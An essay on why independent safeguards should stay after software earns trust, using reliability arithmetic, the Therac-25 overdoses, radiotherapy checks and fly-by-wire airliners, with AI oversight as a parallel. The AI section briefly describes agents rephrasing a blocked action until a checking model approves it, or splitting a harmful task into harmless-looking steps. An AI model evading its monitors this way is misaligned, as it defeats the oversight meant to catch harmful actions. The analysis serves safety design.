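# Removing independent safeguards once software is trusted, from radiotherapy machines to AI systems

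## What an independent safeguard does and what its removal changes

An independent safeguard is a device, system or person that can stop a harmful action even when the thing it guards is wrong. Examples include a door switch that cuts an X-ray machine's beam, a second pilot, and a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Over the past fifty years, computers have taken over control of many dangerous machines, and the people who build, own and regulate those machines have had to decide whether the older safeguards around the software were still worth keeping. Developers and users of AI systems now face a similar decision about the people and programs that check what a model does.

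Suppose a radiotherapy machine has treated patients for years with an interlock in place and has hurt nobody. That record is evidence about the safety of the software and the interlock together. It doesn't show that the interlock can be safely removed, because the software alone can cause harm a thousand times as often.

An interlock blocks an action unless a required physical or logical condition holds. For example, it can keep a radiotherapy beam from starting while the door is open. *Control systems*, a technical guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes interlocks from trips, which act once a plant has left its safe limits and return it to a safe state. A demand is an occasion when either kind of safeguard has to act because the system it guards has gone wrong. Where demands are rare (once a year or less, in HSE's scheme), engineers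 express the safeguard's reliability as a probability of failure on demand.

HSE defines a safeguard as independent if it can act alone, without depending on or being influenced by the control system, other protective measures or common utilities. Even with separate wiring, a safeguard and the system it guards can fail from the same cause if they share a power supply, cable route or maintenance crew. For example, a technician who misreads the manual may set both sensors wrong in the same way. HSE's main remedy for these common-cause failures is diversity, which means using different technology, a different manufacturer or different software for the safeguard. Duplication alone is much less effective. Two control processors of the same design that monitor each other remain "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure", because a design fault in one is also in the other.

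### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose that a machine's software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses, and that its interlock fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Harm requires both failures. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, and harm occurs once in 10 million uses. Without the interlock, the same software causes harm once in 10,000 uses. A clinic that uses the machine 10,000 times a year would go from one injury in a thousand years, on average, to one every year.

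Now suppose that one software error in ten also disables the interlock, perhaps because the interlock takes its reading from the same faulty program. The general formula is

harm per use = p × [β + (1 − β) × q]

where p is the rate of dangerous software errors, q is the interlock's probability of failure on demand, and β is the share of software errors that disable the interlock too. With p at 1 in 10,000, q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 1 in 10, harm comes about once in 100,000 uses. That is a hundred times worse than the independent case, though still ten times better than having no interlock. Buying a better interlock would hardly help: even a perfect one, with q at zero, leaves harm at once in 100,000, since the shared errors go straight past it. And β has to be very small before it stops mattering. At one shared error in a thousand, harm is still twice as frequent as under full independence.

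The symbol comes from safety engineering. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018), a manufacturer's glossary, defines the "beta factor" as the fraction of failures that come from a single cause and happen together. Engineers commonly apply it to duplicate parts inside one safety system. They have less guidance on dependence between a safeguard and the faults it exists to catch, which is the concern here. According to the outline of a seminar session at Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require a safety system to be independent of whatever causes it to be needed, unless designers take the dependence into account, but offer very little advice on how to do that.

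In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same calculation to AI. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, the same rate as a single technique. Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques for making AI models safe and tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses overlap. Their analysis is theoretical and covers methods of training and designing the model itself. They don't analyze monitoring or safety testing, but think these are promising as further layers because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

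Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies software accidents, would reject the first number in the example. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argues that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could simply fix it. In every software accident she had investigated or read about over thirty years, a risk assessment had earlier persuaded decision makers that the accident could not happen. She has a point, because software does not wear out at random. The same input in the same state generally produces the same error, so "once in 10,000 uses" describes how often users happen to produce that input, and a new group of users or a new kind of patient can quickly change the figure. This is a good reason to distrust any value of p derived from analysis alone, but removing the interlock still reduces the number of failures needed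 to cause harm from two to one.

### What a harmless record measures

If a failure has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 300 operations without a complication, for example, a surgeon can claim only that the complication rate is probably below one in a hundred. To derive the rule, let r be the true failure rate, so that the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5%, the usual threshold for calling a result implausible, and taking logarithms gives r ≈ 3/n when r is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged the rule, which they credit to Hanley, on fellow surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They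 recommend it for n above 30.

If a machine has run 30,000 times without hurting anyone, the rule puts the upper limit on harm at 3 in 30,000, or once in 10,000 uses. Because the interlock was in place throughout, that limit applies to the software and interlock together. Dividing it by the interlock's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives the limit for the software alone, which is one dangerous error in every ten uses. The record does not rule out software that bad. Such software would have made about 3,000 dangerous errors, of which the interlock would have missed three on average, with a 5% chance of missing none. An owner who takes 30,000 harmless uses as proof that the software errs less than once in 10,000 is therefore claiming an error rate a thousand times lower than the record supports.

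This effect is called masking. A safeguard hides faults in the guarded system by making them harmless, so nobody counts them. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe a software bug on the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine that did no more than blow fuses. The better the interlock, the less a record without injuries reveals about the software behind it. Medical reviewers face the same general problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing the harms of treatments, tells them to ask how thorough the detection methods were whenever a report lists zero events. Counting injuries is a very poor way to detect software errors when an interlock prevents those errors from causing injury.

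Masking also undermines the common argument that old software can be reused because long service has proved it. Leveson and Turner call this assumption naive because, they argue, safety is a property of the system in which the software runs. HSE, however, accepts that certain "smart" sensors, whose software has few possible variations, may need few extra measures against design faults if they have been used extensively. For some other equipment, it gives weight to a long record of reliability "under similar circumstances", but removing an interlock changes the circumstances.

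An owner can often measure the software's dangerous error rate much better by logging the interlock's trips than by counting injuries, which reveals almost nothing about the software over 30,000 uses. HSE asks that protection systems indicate each demand and show that the necessary action followed. If the log holds three genuine trips in those 30,000 uses, the best estimate of the error rate is once in 10,000, with a 95% upper limit of about once in 3,900. If it holds none, the rule of three applies directly to the software and gives an upper limit of once in 10,000.

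The log has weaknesses. Somebody has to separate genuine demands from nuisance trips, in which the interlock stopped a machine that was working properly. The interlock records only the kinds of error it can sense. It may also have broken without anyone noticing, in which case an empty log is not evidence of safety, so HSE ties the reliability of any protective system to regular proof tests that reveal hidden failures. A substantial software update also restarts the count. Even a perfect log takes a long time to support a very low error rate. To show that the software alone is as safe as the pair in the example, at one harmful error in 10 million uses, an owner would need 30 million uses without a trip. Regulators of nuclear reactors have had to confront the same difficulty.

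### Why safeguards get removed

An interlock costs money to buy, test and repair, and it sometimes stops work for no good reason. Staff notice these stops but not the accidents the interlock prevents. Leveson reports that many hardware engineers trust software so much that they eliminate physical protection that was once common. She has also reviewed new control interfaces that let an operator switch off an alarm without any sign to the next operator that it was off. Competition also encourages developers to drop safeguards. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up, often performance, to make an AI system safe, and they point out that a higher tax creates a stronger incentive to skip it. A clean record then becomes an argument for removing the safeguard, because the longer it has worked, the more it looks like an expense with no benefit.

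*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how organisations come to accept more danger than they intended. Managers press for lower cost and workers look for less effort, and together these pressures move everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation. Layers of protection make this drift hard to notice, because breaching one of several defences has no immediate visible effect, so the defences tend to decay. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift, which shows that the account is coherent but not that any given organisation behaves this way.

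The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called what she found the "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers knew of trouble with the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets, but the shuttle kept returning after each repair, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In a book passage published in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan writes that engineers and managers had developed a shared view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" despite repeated evidence that something was. An owner makes much the same mistake by treating a log full of interlock trips as proof that the interlock can handle the faults.

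This does not mean that every safeguard should stay forever. Rasmussen also observes that people adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up, and that working close to a visible boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that erodes unpredictably. If operators have grown careless because they expect the interlock to catch their mistakes, they may become somewhat more careful once it is removed. The loss would then be smaller than the thousandfold loss in the example, though an owner would have to measure by how much.

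### The counterparts in AI

Several safeguards on AI systems serve the same purpose as an interlock. Some apply to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | A demand | How it can fail along with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who answers approval prompts, the requests for permission that an agent makes before it acts | The agent's next action | The agent proposes something harmful | The person relies on the agent's own description of the action |
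| A safety driver in an automated car | A dangerous manoeuvre | The car fails to brake for a hazard | Fog hides the hazard from both |
| A second reader of a medical scan | A mistaken all-clear | The first reader misses a tumour | The tumour is too faint for either |
| An automated action check, a separate model or program that decides whether an agent's action may run | The agent's next action | The agent proposes something harmful | Both models learned the same blind spot |
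| Restricted access | Anything outside the agent's permissions | The agent tries to reach a forbidden system | The agent is able to change its own permissions |
| An outside evaluator | The release of a model | The developer's own tests miss a dangerous ability | The evaluator repeats the developer's tests |

Of these safeguards, restricted access is the most like a physical interlock. An agent without the password to a database cannot delete the database, however it reasons. The others are less like an interlock because they depend on the judgement of a person or a system.

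A person is much less reliable than a good device. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten when it is needed, and that exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one in a hundred. With a person in place of the interlock, the machine in the worked example would do harm once in 100,000 uses, or at best once in a million. These are planning figures for industrial plants, so they can't be applied directly to a programmer who approves commands or a radiologist who reads scans. A person's miss rate (the share of dangerous actions or conditions that a check lets through) also changes with workload and the quality of the information on the screen. Leveson thinks it is unrealistic to expect operators to catch errors if the design gives them no way to do so.

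Using a second model as the check raises a different difficulty. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) compare AI agents with the fallible people around whom engineers have long designed safe systems. They find many parallels, but argue that generative models are less stable than people, since a small change in wording can greatly change the response. A checking model may therefore block an action in one phrasing and allow it in another. Bellay and colleagues describe how an agent whose action breaks a rule can rephrase essentially the same action until one version gets through. If a check misses one attempt in a thousand and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give the agent nearly a one in ten chance of getting through. An agent can also split some tasks into steps that are each harmless but together amount to something like a cyberattack,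 and a check that looks at one step at a time would not be triggered. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not measure how often either happens.

An interlock acts every time somebody uses the machine, whereas an outside evaluator typically examines a model before release and does not check the millions of uses that follow. A fault the evaluator misses can affect every one of those uses, and the next chance to catch it may not come until the developer submits another model.

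## Therac-25: software checks in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian government-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, ran some of the same software and had at least one of the same dangerous faults, but its hardware interlocks kept that fault from hurting anyone. AECL left many of those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. No authority held an official inquiry, so most of the public record comes from Leveson and Turner, who drew on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They found little about how AECL developed the software and nothing about the background of the one programmer who wrote it.

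### One machine with two beams

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. The electrons themselves can treat shallow tissue. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires them at a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 could do both, switching between them by rotating a turntable that moved different equipment into the beam's path. In the electron position, magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe intensity. In the X-ray position, the beam hit the target, and the X-rays passed through a cone-shaped flattener that made them uniform across the treatment area. A third position, called field light, was for lining up the patient. It put a mirror in the path so that an ordinary light showed where the beam would fall.

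The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. If the machine fires at that current without the target and flattener in place, the patient receives the full beam. Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off until the right equipment was in position.

AECL had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20 produced X-rays and electron beams. Both were older CGR designs to which the partners had added a minicomputer for convenience. The hardware could run without the computer and kept its own safety features. On the Therac-20, these included mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam.

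AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start. The software moved the turntable, checked its position by reading three small switches, and turned the beam on. Some hardware protection remained, such as a system that cut the power when a component failed. But AECL decided not to duplicate all the older mechanisms, and if the software went wrong, often nothing else could stop the beam. Leveson and Turner name cost and faith in software as the usual reasons for such a decision, but they don't give AECL's own.

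### The maker's evidence

In March 1983 AECL carried out a safety analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a hazard and works back through the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They counted a computer error only if faulty hardware or a random disturbance, such as a stray particle, had caused it. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion. They did not justify either figure. If the first is a probability per treatment, then by the rule of three it would take 300 billion treatments without an error to support it. AECL eventually installed eleven machines, which would have needed about a million years to deliver that many treatments at 100 per machine every working day.

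AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". The company had tested a small amount of the software on a simulator, but had done most of its testing by running the whole machine. Even 2,700 hours without a dangerous error would show only that such errors probably occurred less than once every 900 hours.

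The Therac-25's programmer had started from Therac-6 code that dated from 1972, and AECL's engineers had reused routines for electron mode from the Therac-20. The quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents. Any good record this older code had came from machines whose interlocks would have masked its faults.

The Therac-25 had no such interlocks, so its record was better evidence about the software, but that record was far too short. The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an overdose put the upper limit on the overdose rate at about one patient in 170. But patients came back many times. The first man injured at Tyler was due to receive 6,000 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) in doses of 180, or about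 33 sessions. If the average patient had 30, the clinic had given 15,000 treatments, and the limit falls to one treatment in 5,000. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 textbook, that the software worked "tens of thousands of times" before it overdosed anyone. Even 30,000 treatments without an overdose would be consistent with a rate of one in 10,000.

Even these limits are too favourable, because the rule assumes that every trial carries the same risk. The fault at Tyler appeared only when an operator corrected an entry quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice. The lack of accidents in her first months was therefore weak evidence that later treatments would be safe.

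### Six overdoses

A single treatment is typically about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it, though a small area of the body can survive more. The doses below are estimates that physicists and AECL made afterwards.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Injury | AECL's first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Loss of a breast and of the use of an arm | The suspected fault was impossible |
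| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; the patient died of her cancer in November | A faulty turntable switch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in the 1987 case | Chronic ulcer, which surgeons repaired | The machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis, then death after five months | An electrical problem, perhaps at the hospital |
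| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain damage, then death after three weeks | A software fault, once the hospital had reproduced it |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Chest burns; death in April from complications related to the overdose | A second software fault, after a week of checking hardware |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected one of the three switches that sensed the turntable's position. The company changed how the computer read the switches and told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson guesses that the company took such a switch's typical failure probability, about one in 100,000, and combined it with the other interlocks.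 That calculation, like the fault tree, would have left out the software.

When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine could be responsible, and their physicist later cited the number AECL had claimed as a reason. They looked for other causes and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL replied to their enquiry with two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

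Operators had little chance of recognising an overdose either. The Therac-25 stopped often, and one therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many of the error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a minor stop, called a treatment pause, the operator could press the P key to resume, up to five times in a row. At Hamilton the screen showed that the patient had received no dose, so the operator kept trying until the machine locked. One operator testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

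### An edit within eight seconds

The fault at Tyler was a race condition, meaning the result depended on the order in which several parts of the program happened to finish. Both accidents there followed the same steps.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, out of habit, although the prescription was for electrons. One routine read the entry, loaded the settings for an X-ray beam and began to adjust a set of steering magnets, which took about eight seconds.
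2. During those eight seconds, the operator reached the bottom of the screen, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
3. The routine was supposed to notice such edits while it waited. But it looked for them only while a certain marker was set, and it cleared that marker after the first of several short delays. It missed any later edit and kept the X-ray settings.
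4. A different routine did read the new entry, and turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. The program never compared the turntable's position with the beam settings. It displayed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

The beam then hit the patient at X-ray strength, with neither the target nor the flattener in its path. It overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a very low reading. In the March accident, the screen showed 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. The software shut the beam off, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The operator saw "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, and pressed P. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know the patient was trying to get up when the second dose hit him.

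AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce the message. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault depended on the speed of the edit, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. AECL could not reproduce the fault until he explained that the edit had to be fast.

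A different software error caused the second Yakima accident. The operator had rotated the turntable to the field-light position to line up the patient. While the machine waited, the software ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. The operator gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position, just when the counter was at zero. The software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with only the mirror in its path, and the mirror scattered the beam onto the patient's chest.

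AECL fixed the error by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value instead of adding to it. The check that failed was a software substitute for a hardware interlock. It was part of the same program as the commands it guarded and relied on the same shared memory, so one programming error could disable it without warning the operator.

### The blown fuses in Chicago

After the accidents at Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, wondered whether the Therac-20 could fail in the same way. At first he could not reproduce the failure. But his centre taught students on its Therac-20, and he had noticed that, ever since the centre acquired the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class began. This might happen three times a week while beginners were using the machine, then stop for months.

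Borger realised that new students made many different mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which he called "creative methods of editing". He experimented with their editing sequences and found that some matched the blown fuses. Two months after his first attempt, he had traced the failures to the same bug that had caused the deaths at Tyler. On the Therac-20, the bug was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Borger told the FDA, which told the other owners.

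Each of those trips was a demand on the interlock, and together they were the best available evidence about the shared software. Nobody treated them that way, because a blown fuse looks like an electrical problem and replacing it makes the machine work again. If the trips had been logged, somebody might have investigated before the software killed anyone, but logging alone would not have been enough. Borger needed two months even though he knew what kind of fault to look for, and his finding would have helped Therac-25 patients only if AECL had heard of it and recognised the code as its own.

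The same software bug blew fuses on the Therac-20 and killed patients on the Therac-25. The main relevant difference was the hardware around the software, so comparing the two machines comes unusually close to a controlled experiment. This is why Leveson and Turner treat safety as a property of the whole system, and why a company that moves proven software to a new machine needs new evidence that the combination is safe.

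### The independent checks that came late

Several people had asked for an independent check on the turntable before anyone was hurt at Tyler. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would report the turntable's position without going through the computer. Canada's radiation regulator made the same request in November. In January 1986, the Hamilton clinic's lawyer repeated it and reported four more incidents with the turntable. AECL did not install the sensor. Meanwhile, the clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which checked the current from the electron gun. AECL called this interlock redundant, but the users disagreed.

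An independent turntable check would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose, since the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the corrected prescription required but the beam was wrong. A safeguard that checked that the turntable's position matched the beam, or that measured the radiation, would have been more likely to work there.

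AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was a letter asking users to take the cap off the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective. The company and the regulator then spent more than a year on successive versions of a repair plan, and had not yet settled it when the second Yakima accident happened. According to an FDA report, an AECL quality assurance manager said the changes already planned would have prevented that accident.

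In February 1987 the FDA told AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. It also concluded that AECL's corrective action plan needed to include a hardware interlock on the turntable. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and doubted that the known bugs were the only ones.

The final plan, of July 1987, added safeguards that did not depend on finding every bug. The most important was a single-pulse shutdown circuit, which detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse. It worked independently of the software, so its designers did not have to predict which error would cause the next overdose. The plan also added the potentiometer and blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions. After any stop related to the dose,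 operators had to re-enter the whole treatment.

For a further safety analysis, finished in 1988, an outside consultant inspected the code and found no faulty paths in the routines that spread the beam and selected its energy. But the code was so complex, and the time so short, that the inspection could not provide much confidence in those routines. AECL therefore fitted both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The 1983 fault tree had assigned energy selection a one in 100 billion chance of error.

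### How much the missing interlocks explain

Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. However, they do not blame the accidents on the missing interlocks alone, and they reject single-cause explanations in general. They blame overconfidence in the software, AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries, its apparently poor software engineering and its unrealistic risk assessments. They also think it was a serious mistake to fix one bug and expect the machine to be safe.

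The failure to share information probably led to several more victims. In June 1985, the physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could fire an unspread electron beam, and the company's engineers said it could not. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's staff reportedly told Hager that they knew of no other overdoses, although the company knew about the one at Hamilton. American hospitals had no legal duty to report such injuries until 1990. Congressional auditors found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

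Better reporting could have prevented later accidents, but it could not have protected the first patient. An interlock might have, but the software errors behind the first three overdoses remain unknown. The evidence that interlocks would have helped is much stronger for the Tyler accidents, because the Therac-20 had the same bug and its interlocks prevented overdoses. The Hamilton investigation also showed that hardware checks need careful design. A single broken connection could make the turntable's reported position ambiguous, and the pin that locked the turntable could extend even when the turntable was far out of position.

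*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) uses simplified mathematical models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25 to calculate which departures from normal operation each could tolerate. Both models were safe if the operator followed the standard procedure. If the operator switched from electrons to X-rays after making the first entry, only the Therac-20 model was certain to stay safe. (At Tyler, the operator switched from X-rays to electrons.) The researchers then changed the Therac-25 model's terminal to ignore the keyboard until the turntable was in place, which made the two models equally robust without adding hardware.

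The result shows that a software change can protect as well as an interlock against a fault that engineers have already identified. But the model contains only a terminal, a beam and a turntable. It omits the counter that rolled over to zero in the second Yakima fault, so a repair that made the two machines equal in the model could have left that fault in place. An interlock can also stop errors that nobody has thought to model, and this is its main advantage.

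### What changed afterwards

In her 2017 review, thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found that some practices had improved. Detailed records of what a machine did were now common, whereas computers in the 1980s had too little memory to keep them. But engineers often collected so much data that they could not spot a growing danger until after an accident. Overconfidence in reused software was still "rampant", and radiation overdoses had continued. She considered the FDA's first response to the Therac-25 impressive but its later follow-through weak, because it emphasized reporting accidents more than preventing them.

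Leveson also warns against treating the Therac-25's bugs as typical. In almost all software accidents, she writes, the program did what its specification required, and the specification was wrong. More thorough testing against the specification will not reveal such an error. A separate interlock may prevent the resulting accident, provided its designers did not start from the same mistaken specification.

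She points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme as an alternative to calculated risks. The programme bases decisions on facts that people can verify by observation, measurement or test, and excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years. In the 54 years that followed, it lost none of the submarines in the programme. That record is impressive, but the programme also made other changes, so we can't tell how much this rule contributed.

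Radiotherapy has since automated much more of its work, including treatment planning, and clinics rely on medical physicists to review the plans. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested this safeguard by planting errors in 5 of 20 AI-generated prostate cancer plans. Some had the wrong dose, and others had the wrong margin, the extra tissue around the tumour that the beam should cover. Five physicists caught about 80% of the wrong doses. Two missed every wrong margin. The other three caught them all but also flagged many correct plans, and even the best of the three accepted only 63% of the correct plans. The percentages are rough because the physicists all came from one institution and saw few errors, but the results still show that a reviewer can be a good safeguard against one kind of error and useless against another.

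Clinics have also measured how much each of their checks contributes. Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, examined 4,407 incidents reported by staff at two clinics, none of which harmed a patient. For the 292 potentially most serious, they assessed which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. A physicist's review of the plan could have caught 63%, and every other check less than half. Seven checks together reached 97%, and adding more brought no improvement. In practice, checks may do worse. Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, found that physicists' review had actually caught only 7 of 22 reported errors for which it was the main check. Measuring the planned beam before treatment, a common safeguard, could have detected just 1.4% of the incidents in Ford's study,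 according to *A pathway away from measurement‐based patient‐specific QA*, a 2025 review that argues for dropping it. This is a much better argument for removing a safeguard than AECL ever had, because it rests on a count of what the safeguard catches. But such a count includes only errors that have already happened and been noticed. Decabooter and Nijsten (2026), in *Evidence-based design of a patient-specific quality assurance program*, analysed 18,558 plans at a Dutch clinic. They point out that some calculated checks use the same beam data as the planning software, so they will miss errors in those data that an independent measurement can reveal. The clinic found no such error in five years, so a count of past catches would not have reflected the measurement's ability to detect one.

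## Aircraft flight controls: computers in place of mechanical backups, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus developed the A320 airliner without most of the traditional control cables while AECL was selling a radiotherapy machine without the traditional interlocks. Airbus replaced the cables with several new layers of protection, and airliners of this kind have had a very good safety record. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service nearly thirty years after the A320, still had mechanical controls. But Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS and weakened the protections around it during development. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

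### From cables to computers

On a conventional airliner, cables and rods carry the pilot's movements towards the surfaces that steer the aircraft. On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how designers made the change in steps. Concorde had analogue electrical controls but kept a mechanical backup for pitch, roll and yaw. In the early 1980s, the Airbus A310 used digital computers only for its flaps, slats and spoilers, the movable panels that change a wing's lift and drag. If those computers stopped, the crew had more work but could still fly the aircraft.

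The A320's computers controlled every surface, so losing all of them would have been far more serious. Airbus therefore kept two mechanical links, one from the pedals to the rudder and one from a hand wheel to the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that balances the aircraft in pitch. Pilots could use these to hold the aircraft steady while they tried to restart the computers. The A340-600, which entered service in 2002, had fully electrical rudder control, with no mechanical link from the pedals.

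On the A350, an electrical backup replaces the old mechanical one. It takes over if all the main computers fail or lose their power, and it shares nothing with them. It has its own generator, which runs on hydraulic pressure, and its own control module, which uses simple rules to move the elevators, the rudder and the inboard ailerons.

Airbus also tested the idea with pilots long before it sold the A320. *The Past Shapes the Future* (Traverse, 2026) lists trials on Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985, and describes the A320 as "careful disruption". The design reduced weight and provided flight envelope protection, control rules that stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft or overloading its structure. It was disruptive because software now had a critical job and could limit what the pilot did.

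### Why the computers differ

Each Airbus flight control computer is a pair of computers running different software. One commands the control surfaces and the other monitors it. If their results differ significantly, either can disconnect the pair from the rest of the aircraft, and another pair takes over almost immediately. On the A340-600, four of these pairs can control pitch, and any one is enough. Three would meet the safety target, and the fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one out of order.

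Four identical computers could all fail from the same cause, the weakness HSE describes in duplicate processors, so Airbus uses two types. On the A380, the primary and secondary computers have different processors, and separate tools generate their code. They are also built to different specifications, which matters because two teams that write different programs from the same specification will both reproduce any mistake in it. The secondary computers provide fewer protections and are designed with less regard for passenger comfort, and Traverse and colleagues consider them more robust because they do less.

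Airbus aircraft have needed the protection of having two types of computer at least twice. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both of its elevator and aileron computers, because one batch contained a component that could not quite tolerate the specified temperatures. On an A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases, identical computers failed together, but the aircraft still had computers of the other type.

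Keeping the two types different has become harder. As the number of component suppliers shrinks, two design teams that choose parts independently are more likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus used to rely on chance to keep the designs different, but now has the teams agree to pick different components.

The computers also have simpler modes for when sensors fail. Three units measure the aircraft's speed, attitude and motion. If only one still works, the computers partly check it against independent instruments such as an accelerometer. They also warn the pilot of danger instead of preventing it. If all three fail, the control surfaces respond to the stick much as they would on a conventional aircraft.

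Pilots have to do more in these simpler modes, often at a bad moment. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its stall protection, and the crew stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Having several probes did not help, because they were of the same type and failed from the same cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) recounts the French investigators' finding that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem or find the right procedure.

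### What certification demanded

Regulators required that a catastrophic failure of the flight controls be "extremely improbable", meaning it could occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. They also required that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The same rule applied to a single failure combined with an earlier, undetected one, unless the airline followed very strict maintenance rules.

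Nobody could have shown from experience that the flight controls would fail catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. When Traverse and colleagues wrote in 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown a little over 40 million. Even if their flight controls had never failed catastrophically, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 75 times the target. The case for removing the cables therefore had to rest on the design, and above all on the claim that its layers would not fail together.

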